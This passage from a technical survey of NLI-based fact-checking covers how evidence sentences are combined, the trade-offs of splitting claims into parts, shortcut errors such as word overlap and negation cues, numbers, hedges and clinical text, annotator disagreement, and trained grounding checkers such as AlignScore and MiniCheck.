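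Even when everything fits, the premise may contain misleading text. The fifth sentence retrieved for the Jardine claim was about Ray Jardine, an American rock climber. In a joined premise, the model has to distinguish him from the man in the claim. In tests by Laban and colleagues, some NLI models also handled long premises much worse than others.

### Combining vectors instead of scores

Around 2020, many FEVER systems still processed each sentence separately but combined the results before reducing them to probabilities. The network turns each claim-sentence pair into a vector of several hundred numbers. Max-pooling takes the highest value at each position across all the sentences, and a trained final layer turns the pooled vector into a verdict.

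In a simplified example, each sentence has a vector of two numbers. The first indicates whether the sentence confirms the instrument, and the second whether it confirms the nationality. The two Jardine sentences could then have the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Max-pooling gives (0.9, 0.9), which keeps both halves of the proof. Two sentences about nationality would give (0.1, 0.9). The final layer can tell these cases apart, which no rule over the pair scores could do. The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings, and the network has to learn how to use them from labeled multi-sentence claims. Someone who downloads an ordinary NLI model and uses only its three probabilities therefore can't use this kind of max-pooling.

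Tymoshenko and Moschitti (2021) ran the most useful comparison of these methods in *Strong and Light Baseline Models for Fact-Checking Joint Inference*. They gave every method the same five retrieved sentences per claim and measured accuracy on FEVER's development set.

| Method | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label of the top-ranked sentence | 75.96% | – |
| Vote over separately labeled sentences | 77.85% | – |
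| Sentences joined into one premise | 79.25% | 80.31% |
| Max-pooling of vectors | 79.82% | 81.16% |
| Weighted sum of vectors | 80.01% | 81.30% |
| Graph network | 80.06% | 80.77% |

The "vote" is close to the larger-score-wins rule described earlier. It discards the sentences labeled "not enough information" and takes the label with the highest raw score among the rest. The weighted sum is like max-pooling, except that it multiplies each sentence's vector by a learned weight for that sentence's importance, then adds the vectors.

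All the joint methods beat the vote, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. The gap could hardly be much larger, since only about 6% of the development claims are supported or refuted claims that need several sentences. RoBERTa-large reached 79.57% when trained and tested on only the top sentence, less than a point below its result with five joined sentences. Tymoshenko and Moschitti suggest that part of this may come from clues in the wording of the claims, which let a model guess some verdicts without using the evidence. FEVER is therefore a weak test of whether a system can combine sentences.

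Sathe and Park (2021), in *Automatic Fact-Checking with Document-level Annotations using BERT and Multiple Instance Learning*, also found only a small gain from extra sentences. Their system scores each sentence separately and averages the scores using learned weights. Accuracy on Wikipedia claims was 80.9% with one sentence, 81.6% with three and 81.9% with five. A weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it, so two weak scores can't combine into strong support. The gain probably came from cases where the top-ranked sentence was the wrong one.

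### Graphs and evidence sets

The graph network in the table belongs to the same family of systems as Zhou and colleagues' GEAR. GEAR treats each evidence sentence as a point in a graph and connects every point to every other. Each layer replaces a sentence's vector with an average of all the vectors, weighted by the sentences' estimated relevance to one another. After one layer, the vector for the guitarist sentence can also contain information about Jardine's nationality. When Zhou and colleagues inspected the weights for this claim, they found that most of the weight for each of the five sentences went to the two that make up the proof.

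GEAR reached 74.84% accuracy on the development set, 1.17 points higher than joining the sentences did. Zhou and colleagues also report that two graph layers raised accuracy on their multi-sentence subset from 66.17% to 67.44% with one method of combining the results and from 65.03% to 67.56% with another. But 85% of that subset has the label "not enough information", so always giving that answer would have scored 85%. The gains may have come from recognizing missing evidence rather than from combining sentences.

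Tymoshenko and Moschitti's results suggest that the graph was unnecessary, because the simpler ways of combining vectors did about as well. *A Multi-Level Attention Model* reached a similar conclusion with a network that relates the words of all five sentences to one another without a graph.

Subramanian and Lee tried to assemble complete proofs before judging them. Their system retrieves up to three sentences, then follows the links in each one to look for sentences that complete the proof. For the Rodney King claim, a sentence that mentions Los Angeles County could lead to the county's page. A search based on the claim alone might miss that page because the claim never names the county. The system joins each group of linked sentences into an evidence set and runs the model on it. Without the second round of retrieval, accuracy fell from 75.77% to 73.53%.

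They also compared ways of combining the evidence sets. A logical rule that accepted support or refutation from any one set reached 68.92%, below the 69.92% from using only the top-ranked set. This fits the earlier finding that one bad score can determine a verdict. Joining all the sets into one text gave 74.87%.

The full system combines the sets in two ways. One takes a weighted average of their separate verdict scores, and the other lets the sets exchange information before a verdict. Exchanging information worked better for claims that need several sentences. The average worked better for claims that need only one, where mixing sentences seems to do some harm, and it was also better at recognizing claims without enough evidence.

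### Splitting the claim

The other approach is to leave the evidence sentences alone and split the claim. Claim decomposition divides "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist" into "Al Jardine is American" and "Al Jardine is a rhythm guitarist". The checker then scores every evidence sentence against each of these sub-claims. The entailment scores might look like this, assuming that the program has restored his name in the second sentence:

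| Evidence sentence | Whole claim | "is American" | "is a rhythm guitarist" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American musician | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Best known as rhythm guitarist | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| **Maximum** | **0.15** | **0.96** | **0.94** |

A claim counts as supported only if all its sub-claims do. Here both sub-claims have high maximum entailment scores, so the claim is supported, and the checker can show a separate sentence as evidence for each. If the page didn't mention his nationality, the checker could report that this part lacked evidence.

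This works because the two properties are independent statements about a person the claim names. The Rodney King claim is harder to split. "The riots took place in a county" is trivial, and "That county is the most populous in the USA" can't be checked on its own. The useful sub-claims would name Los Angeles County, but a program can get that name only from the evidence. It would have to check the first part, insert the county's name into the second, and then check the second part.

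Splitting can also remove a connection between facts. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about music stimulating the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. The extracted claims included "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". These could both be true even if music had no effect on dopamine, so checking them separately does not check the original statement's link between music and dopamine.

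Splitting also has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into two claims, one for each state, but that a program could go on to extract "California exists". Trivial sub-claims like this are easy to support, so they inflate any score based on the share of supported sub-claims, though they do no harm under the all-parts rule.

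### How errors compound

If a checker judges each of four sub-claims correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four judgments are right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. For two sub-claims it is 90%, and for six it is 74%. If the errors tend to occur together, the figure for four is higher, up to 95%. It cannot be below 80%, because the chance of at least one error is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%.

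If a claim is supported, the checker reaches the correct verdict only when all four judgments are right, which happens 81% of the time. If one of the four sub-claims lacks support, the checker wrongly accepts the claim only when it accepts that sub-claim and the other three. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95³, or 4%, so the verdict is correct 96% of the time. Under the all-parts rule, the checker therefore rarely accepts a claim with an unsupported part, but it rejects many supported claims.

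Developers can make the rule less strict by averaging the sub-claim scores instead of taking the minimum. If four sub-claims have maximum entailment scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.40, the minimum is 0.40 and the ordinary mean is 0.81. The harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight, is 0.71. If the last score is 0.10 instead, the minimum is 0.10, the mean is 0.74 and the harmonic mean is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5 on the harmonic mean, the claim would pass with the doubtful sub-claim but fail with the clearly unsupported one. Kamoi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they found the minimum too sensitive to mistakes by the NLI model or in splitting the claim.

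Splitting also introduces errors. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can make the final verdict wrong even if the checker judges every sub-claim correctly. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods of extracting claims from chatbot answers. The least reliable method extracted an average of 4.6 claims per sentence, and 89.1% of its claims followed from the source text. If its errors were independent, about 41% of sentences would yield at least one claim that did not follow. Their own method, Claimify, extracted an average of 3.3 claims per sentence, and 99.0% of its claims followed from the source text, which reduces the figure to about 3% of sentences under the same assumption.

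An extracted claim can follow from its source and still lead to the wrong verdict. One example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker would then reject the claim even though the original sentence was correct. Claimify tries to resolve ambiguous wording before it splits a sentence, and it extracts nothing if the context does not settle the meaning.

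### The evidence from WICE

WICE provides some of the best evidence that splitting can help. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-3 six worked examples and asked it to split each Wikipedia sentence into individual facts, which produced an average of three sub-claims per sentence. Crowd workers then labeled each sub-claim as supported, partially supported or not supported.

About 56% of the sub-claims had full support, but only 33% of the whole claims did. If the parts of a claim were supported independently, about 17% of three-part claims would have full support, so well-supported parts evidently tend to occur together. Another 55% of the claims had partial support. An ordinary NLI model would label most of these neutral, as it would a claim about an unrelated subject.

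Most of the splits were accurate, but in 7.7% of claims the sub-claims left out some information, and 2.3% of the sub-claims misrepresented the original. Altogether, 8.6% of claims had at least one of these errors. The error rate was similar in *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, where 11 of 120 passages had problems, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting the splits changed the scores of those passages by an average of only 0.07, so most of the errors were minor.

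Kamoi and colleagues tested whether splitting helped two sizes of T5 on several datasets. Splitting raised the smaller model's AUROC from 79.2% to 83.3% on WICE, from 83.7% to 86.1% on a set of long paraphrases, and from 86.7% to 89.7% on one-sentence news summaries. The larger model gained only 0.5 points on the summaries, where it started at 93.2%, and lost 0.7 points on the paraphrases.

Splitting claims didn't remove the need for longer premises. About 64% of the sub-claims in WICE with full or partial support needed more than one evidence sentence. Replacing single sentences with chunks as premises raised F1 on sub-claims from 0.776 to 0.834 for the model trained only on ANLI, and from 0.812 to 0.873 after training on WICE. A checker for claims like these should probably both split the claims and use chunks as premises.

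### When splitting helps

Other results are less favorable to splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024), which tests models that check statements against a document, found that splitting made almost no difference when GPT-4 was the checker and had mixed results for smaller specialized models. Claims typically had two to four parts, so splitting required two to four times as many checks. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research in which splitting helped weaker checkers more than stronger ones, which matches the pattern in the WICE experiments. A strong model can presumably handle several facts at once, so it gains little from simpler claims, while bad splits still reduce its accuracy.

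Splitting claims too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that its system sometimes failed to split a claim with several parts. The checker then accepted the whole claim on evidence for only some of the parts.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* uses separate maxima for entailment and contradiction. It compares its system's results on PubMedQA with and without splitting, keeping the NLI model and thresholds the same.

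| Model that splits the question | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Risk at 80% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.550 | 0.313 | 0.472 |
| FLAN-T5 large | 0.560 | 0.374 | 0.463 |
| Mistral Large | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.350 | 0.254 | 0.656 |

Checking claims whole was 17.5 points more accurate than splitting them with Mistral Large and 20 points more accurate than splitting them with GPT-5.2. Only the splits from FLAN-T5, the smallest of the three models, did as well as no splitting. Accuracy differed little on SciFact, but that result is uninformative because every correct verdict in that test appears to be "not enough evidence".

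The researchers argue that the system improves without splitting because it is less certain and withholds more answers, which lowers its measured risk. That can't explain the accuracy figures, which are measured at full coverage, where the system withholds nothing. It can't explain the risk at 80% coverage either, because every version withholds the same share of answers there.

False contradictions are a more likely cause. The system answers "no" if even one critical condition is contradicted. A question with ten evidence sentences requires ten pair scores if it stays whole and forty if the language model splits it into four critical conditions. If 3% of pairs produced a false contradiction and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false contradiction would rise from 26% to 70%. Larger language models may write more conditions, or more specific ones, which creates more opportunities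 for error. The researchers observe that FLAN-T5 produced fewer speculative conditions.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the benefit of splitting a claim depends on matching each sub-claim with its own evidence. They split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the shortest passages in news articles that settled each one. A language model then judged the rumors. Splitting substantially improved its verdicts when each sub-claim came with its own passages. When each sub-claim came with the full evidence instead, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. It also did not help on two other datasets with the same setup.

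Some of the improvement probably came from the annotators removing irrelevant text, which would have made the task easier even without splitting. The result is still encouraging for NLI checkers, because taking the maximum score for each sub-claim automatically matches it with a sentence. But the match depends on the accuracy of the pair scores, and the checker also has to score the irrelevant sentences that annotators would have removed.

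Akhter and colleagues also replaced the correct sub-claim labels with predicted ones. Wrong predictions of true or false harmed the final verdict more than cautious predictions of "unverified". This is a reason for a checker with separate entailment and contradiction maxima to require stronger evidence before marking a sub-claim as contradicted, since a single contradiction can refute the whole claim, while an unverified sub-claim leaves it at "not enough evidence".

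## What the model gets wrong on a single pair

A checker can retrieve the right sentence and split the claim sensibly but still return the wrong verdict because the NLI model mislabels the pair. Some of these mistakes come from shortcuts the model learned in training. Others involve content that the training pairs rarely included, such as numbers and hedges. People also sometimes disagree about the right label.

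### Labels guessed from the hypothesis

Models can often label an NLI pair correctly from the hypothesis alone, even though the label should depend on the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% on SNLI with a neural network. Their method beat always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

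The clues come from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. For each premise, a worker had to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradicting sentence. To get an entailed sentence quickly, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", or exact numbers with phrases such as "at least". For a neutral sentence they added a purpose or a cause, and for a contradiction they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example about two dogs in a field has "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

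A high score from the hypothesis alone shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the premise depends on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones in SNLI, and 86.2% and 59.3% in MultiNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so ESIM must have been using the premises as well. But its overall SNLI score of 85.8% overstated how well it used them.

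SNLI hypotheses still contain clues to the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% accuracy on SNLI for a small modern network given only the hypothesis, against 89.4% with the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences written by three language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI.

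Expert writers seem to leave fewer clues. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, a hypothesis-only model scored about 60% on sentences by ordinary annotators and up to 14% lower on sentences by experts. But the model had trained only on the ordinary annotators' sentences, so it may have missed clues particular to the experts.

### Shared words taken for entailment

"The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test made of 30,000 such pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis always reuses words from the premise but follows from it in only half of the pairs.

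BERT, trained on MultiNLI, got nearly all of the true entailments right and did badly on the rest. None of the hypotheses below follows from its premise:

| Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | 0% |
| The actor and the doctor saw the artist. | The actor saw the doctor. | 39% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The doctor resigned. | 49% |
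| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% |

MultiNLI has few training examples that contradict the rule that word overlap means entailment. Among pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled entailment and only 261 with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can treat negation as a sign of contradiction in these pairs and still use the word-overlap rule elsewhere. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs.

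People also find HANS difficult. Crowd workers got 76% right, though three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis, so they were probably not relying on shared words.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data largely solved the problem for BERT and did not lower its MultiNLI accuracy. But when McCoy and colleagues left the passive examples with entailment out of those pairs and kept the passive examples without it, BERT scored 0% on the kind they had left out. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails anything.

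Newer models do better, though not because standard training has changed much. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but still only 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs that are not entailments. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, with large differences between runs. The stronger DeBERTa-large scored 79.1% on HANS as a whole in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025). Since half the pairs are entailments, it must have got at least 58% of the others right, which is far above BERT but well below the linguists.

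The shortcut also appears in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that ignores meaning and predicts entailment for the highest word overlap, contradiction for the middle range and neutral for the lowest. The rule had a weighted F1 of 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on a version filtered to be hard.

### Negation, and verdicts without evidence

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) illustrates the negation shortcut with the premise "A person is sleeping" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping". A model could predict contradiction from the word "nobody" alone. That prediction would be correct here, which is why training doesn't remove the shortcut. The shortcut fails when the evidence supports the negated claim. "The house is empty" entails "Nobody is sleeping in the house", but a model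 that relies on the word "nobody" would label the pair a contradiction.

In fact-checking data, a model can also often guess the verdict from the claim's wording alone. FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted claims, as were 88% of those of "failed to" and 86% of those of "only ever". Given only the claim, BERT got 61.7% of the verdicts right, compared with 33.3% for guessing at random among the three verdicts. The best system at the time, which also read the evidence, was only about 8 points better.

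Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and evidence sentence for each pair they tested, so that a model couldn't predict the label from the claim's wording alone. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" comes with a Wikipedia sentence that supports it. They added "Tim Roth is an American actor" and an invented sentence that supports that. Swapping the two evidence sentences gives two refuted pairs, so each claim is supported once and refuted once. BERT's accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones, where guessing would score 50%.

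When the training examples were reweighted so that phrases such as "did not" no longer predicted a verdict, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. Other changes to the training method gave similar results. The best of those compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66.3%.

Even a stronger model can often guess the label from the claim alone. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa distinguished supported from refuted FEVER claims 79.1% of the time without evidence and 92.2% of the time with it. Many downloadable models are trained on FEVER, and they risk marking true claims that contain a negation as contradicted, because a phrase like "did not" can raise the contradiction score of every evidence sentence.

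Much larger models still make mistakes with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives the example of an open-weight language model that used "bird" to complete a sentence about an animal that cannot fly. The researchers traced such mistakes to parts of the network that promote the answer that would be right without the "not". When they switched some of these parts off, the models mostly preferred the correct answer. The models had evidently processed the negation, but these parts outweighed its effect. These were text generators finishing sentences, so the result does not give an error rate for NLI classifiers.

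### What contrastive data changed

Changing the data worked better than changing the training method. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, applied the mirror-image idea on a large scale to create VitaminC. They collected 107,056 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, and where possible annotators wrote one claim that was true only before the edit and another that was true only after. One edit raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius had sold fewer than 5 million units, and the new one refutes it. Because the two sentences are nearly identical, a model can't get both right by looking only at the claim or by counting shared words.

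A small model trained on FEVER changed its verdict only 56% of the time when the evidence for a FEVER claim was replaced with a version that called for a different verdict. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, and raised a larger model's rate from 65% to 91%. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER pairs barely changed.

The larger model's accuracy on the 2019 mirror-image pairs rose from 87.1% to 94.8%. The first figure is already far above BERT's 58.3%, so better models had closed much of that gap without new data. (The comparison is not exact, because the older figure seems to leave out the original FEVER pairs, which are easier.)

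Contrastive data helped much less with other kinds of difficulty. On the adversarial dataset ANLI, the larger model scored 36.4% after training on MultiNLI and 40.1% after training on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, not far above guessing. Training on ANLI itself helps more, and DeBERTa-large reached 68.1% on ANLI in the 2025 study that also tested it on HANS. Many current models are therefore trained on a broad mixture of datasets. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses one of Laurer's larger models, trained on 885,242 pairs from 33 datasets. The paper names five of the datasets, including MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI but not VitaminC.

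### Numbers and dates

Sentence-pair data rarely require a model to compare two quantities. In SNLI the numbers are mostly small counts of people and animals, and workers writing entailed sentences often made them vaguer, for example by changing "a woman and two men" to "at least three people". A model can learn that "at least" goes with entailment without learning that 5.264 is more than 5.

VitaminC is a good test of this because its real Wikipedia edits often change a figure, and its annotators avoided copying exact values into the claims. The larger model scored 49.3% on the real edits after training on MultiNLI and 58.6% after training on FEVER. Adding VitaminC to either training set raised its score to about 89%. Models can evidently learn the skill, but a model that has never trained on such pairs may be poor at it even if it scores 89% on MultiNLI, as the larger model did.

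Different units add a conversion step. "The bridge is 3 kilometres long" contradicts "The bridge is over 2 miles long" because 2 miles is about 3.2 kilometres. The VitaminC scores do not report such cases separately, so a model with high scores may still fail on them. When many claims contain measurements, it is better to extract the numbers and compare them with ordinary code.

Dates are harder because a sentence can be true when written and false later. Schuster and colleagues used the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019. A model trained on FEVER might call the claim refuted just because it contains "failed to". That verdict would have been wrong before her win and right afterwards, but for a bad reason. Pairing the claim with versions of her Wikipedia page from before and after the win would expose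 the mistake, which a test using only the later version would miss.

### Hedges, scope and cause

Small words such as "may" and "only" can decide whether a claim follows from the evidence. "The drug may reduce pain" does not entail "The drug reduces pain", and "The trial enrolled adults" does not entail "The trial enrolled only adults". The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on overlap would tend to accept the stronger claim. Some small words are also associated with particular labels in training data. In MultiNLI, "some", "sometimes" and "various" are among the strongest signs of entailment, because workers used them to make statements safely vague.

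HANS includes several pairs of this type. "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept". A sentence that begins with "certainly" entails the rest of the sentence, but one that begins with "probably" does not. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on other HANS-like pairs and held back the adverb examples, which it still handled well. As with numbers, the failure seems to come more from the training data than from the network.

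Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, checked whether language models kept such hedges when they summarised menstrual health records for patients. A typical error was to write "Your cycle is irregular" instead of "Your cycle may be irregular". They used an NLI model to look for unsupported statements, but measured lost hedges separately by searching statements based on uncertain data for words such as "may", "might" and "likely". On average, about 30% of these statements were too definite when the summariser had no special instructions, and about 25% were with the full set of constraints. A word search would miss a hedge like "it is too early to tell", but it doesn't depend on an NLI model detecting one small word.

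Causal claims are difficult in both directions. In their work on checking answers to questions, Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Henry Flagler built a railroad along Florida's east coast, and that towns grew and farmland was cultivated along the line. The model did not find that the sentence entailed that the growth was a result of the railroad. They counted this as a mistake, and most readers would probably agree, although strictly the sentence says only that the towns grew in the same place.

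In medicine, the strict reading is safer. "Patients who took the drug had fewer strokes" does not entail "The drug prevents strokes", because those patients may have been healthier to begin with. But a model may label this pair neutral for a poor reason. The word "because" is one of the strongest signs of a neutral pair in MultiNLI, since workers often made a sentence neutral by adding an invented cause. A model that learned this pattern would tend to label causal claims neutral even when the evidence came from a randomised trial and stated the cause outright.

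### Clinical and scientific text

Accuracy also drops when the evidence comes from a different kind of text than the training pairs. Chen and colleagues took an NLI model that scored 90.2% on MultiNLI and applied it to the question-answering dataset SQuAD 2.0. It accepted 82.5% of the right answers and rejected 78.5% of the wrong ones, even though choosing between two outcomes is in principle easier than choosing among three. In a much worse case, the larger model from the VitaminC experiments scored 38% on MultiNLI after training on FEVER, compared with 89% after training on MultiNLI itself.

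In scientific text, a difference that looks minor to an outsider can change the meaning. "The drug improved progression-free survival" means that patients went longer before their disease worsened or they died. It does not entail "The drug helped patients live longer". A model trained on captions and general prose has little opportunity to learn such distinctions. Large language models are not necessarily better at them. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, cites an F1 score of 51.77% for Llama-2 on pairs from computer science journals, though Llama-2 is a very old model.

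One remedy is further training on medical pairs. Ayadi and colleagues used a model trained on both MultiNLI and MedNLI, a clinical dataset. But they cite research showing that clinical NLI datasets contain the same kind of clues as SNLI, and that models trained on them still perform worse when the text changes. So a good score on MedNLI is not enough to show that a model will work on another hospital's notes.

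*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested nli-deberta-v3-small, an NLI model without medical training, on 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model scored each summary sentence against the entire trial record, and Williams averaged the entailment probabilities over each summary. One annotator rated 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The correlation between mean entailment and this rating was −0.058 (p = 0.686), so there was no detectable relationship between the score and the worst problem.

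With 51 summaries, a correlation is very imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.33 to +0.22, so a strong relationship is unlikely, but there could be no relationship or a weak but useful one. The average of all six ratings had a correlation of +0.304 with mean entailment, with an interval of +0.03 to +0.53. The two intervals overlap, so the study does not clearly show that entailment is worse at detecting unsupported claims than at detecting other faults. The ratings also came from a single annotator, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed, and random errors in ratings pull a correlation toward zero.

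The design may also have hidden a real relationship. The average entailment score was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the language model, so most sentences scored low whether or not the record supported them. A trial record with all its results may often have exceeded the model's input limit. Averaging can also hide one invented sentence, as in SummaC, especially when the other sentences score low.

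Williams offers a different explanation, that a plausible invented claim gets a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. That would explain a normal contradiction score, but not a normal entailment score. A statement that the record neither supports nor contradicts is neutral, and an accurate model would give it a low entailment probability. If the model gave such statements high entailment probabilities, it was wrong, but the study has no labels for individual sentences that could show this. The study is a reason to distrust averaged whole-record scores on clinical text, but it doesn't show how well the maximum over single sentences would have done.

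### Support that is not entailment

Many readers would count evidence as support that even a perfect NLI model would not label as entailment. Mor-Lan and Levi (2024), in *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI*, labeled pairs of statements from news articles by whether one makes the other more or less credible as a fact. They found that 84% of the supporting pairs were not entailments and 63% of the undermining pairs were not contradictions. For instance, "The finance minister resigned on Monday after a cabinet row" supports "The government is divided" but does not entail it, because the government might have since united behind a successor. Mor-Lan and Levi suggest that judging such pairs depends on world knowledge and advanced reasoning.

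Whether a claim checker should reject evidence that only makes a claim more likely depends on the checker's purpose. If it checks whether a citation supports a sentence, it probably should. Chen and colleagues reviewed 300 cases in which their NLI model disagreed with the official answers. In 67 of them, the answer was right but the accompanying text did not establish it, so the model correctly rejected it. Another 135 were mistakes by the model, and in 109 of those it rejected an answer that the text did support. A checker for rumors, however, would lose most of its useful evidence if it accepted only entailment.

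How strictly entailment is defined also affects how to read some very low scores. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that Larry used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he used some less usual method. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested NLI models on 188 pairs that depend on implications like these, with entailment or contradiction as the only correct labels. DeBERTa-v3-large answered neutral every time and scored 0%. BART-large also scored 0%, and RoBERTa-large got 5 pairs right. The models failed to detect what the wording implies. But a speaker could add "by pressing the brake" to the second sentence without contradicting it, so under a strict definition of entailment, neutral is a defensible answer to all 188 pairs.

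### When annotators disagree

The PASCAL organisers defined entailment by what people would typically infer, which leaves the correct label unclear when people infer different things. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had annotators rate pairs from five NLI datasets on a sliding scale. Disagreement often persisted when they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. The models' uncertainty did not match the annotators'. They concluded that models should predict the whole range of human judgments instead of a single label.

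On this view, disagreement among readers is information that the label "entailment" leaves out. A user can get that information from a checker whose score reflects how divided readers are. The calibration tests by Tao and colleagues showed that majority labels lose it.

*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) argues the opposite for one type of sentence. "She began the book" leaves out a verb, and most people fill in "reading". She might have begun writing it, so the sentence does not entail that she began reading. Crowd workers disagreed about such pairs, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of imagining the other situation. It holds that usually only one label is correct, and that collecting the full range of answers would just record how many people missed the alternative. HANS provides similar evidence. Crowd workers got about a quarter of the pairs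 wrong, but the linguists got nearly all of them right, so most of the disagreement there was error.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's result rules out carelessness as the cause of the disagreement, but not a shared mistake, which would also persist as ratings accumulate. If 40% of people fail to think of writing, 1,000 ratings will show the same split as 100.

A team building a test set could distinguish labeling errors from real disagreement by showing annotators the reading they had missed and asking again. If most of them changed their answers, the original label was wrong, and the team should correct it before anyone trains on it. If they understood the other reading and still disagreed, no single label would be right, and a score near the middle would be accurate. For example, people might disagree about whether "The museum is free" is true of a museum that charges for special exhibitions.

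## How NLI models compare with trained grounding checkers and language models

There are two main alternatives to an NLI model that scores single sentences. One is a small model, usually called a grounding checker, trained to judge a claim against a whole passage. The other is a large language model prompted with the claim and all the evidence at once. Both can combine the two sentences about Al Jardine, which no rule applied to separate scores for each claim-sentence pair can do.

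### Small models trained on passages

AlignScore, released in 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrasing and summarization. It follows the SummaC procedure but uses larger pieces of evidence. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text being checked into sentences, then takes each sentence's highest score over the chunks and averages these scores.

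*MiniCheck* argues that NLI datasets contain too few claims that state several facts and take several sentences to prove, so it uses language models to write examples. In its first method, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that prove it only in combination. For "The museum is free on Mondays", the two might be "The museum waives its fee whenever the library is closed" and "The library closes on Mondays." GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences. To get an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out, and the method keeps the result if a further GPT-4 check confirms that the fact no longer follows.

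The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a chunk of text in one sentence. The researchers then delete the chunk's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 labels which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. The researchers also pair each summary with other chunks of the same document. Both methods produce evidence that is on topic but incomplete, unlike random mismatches.

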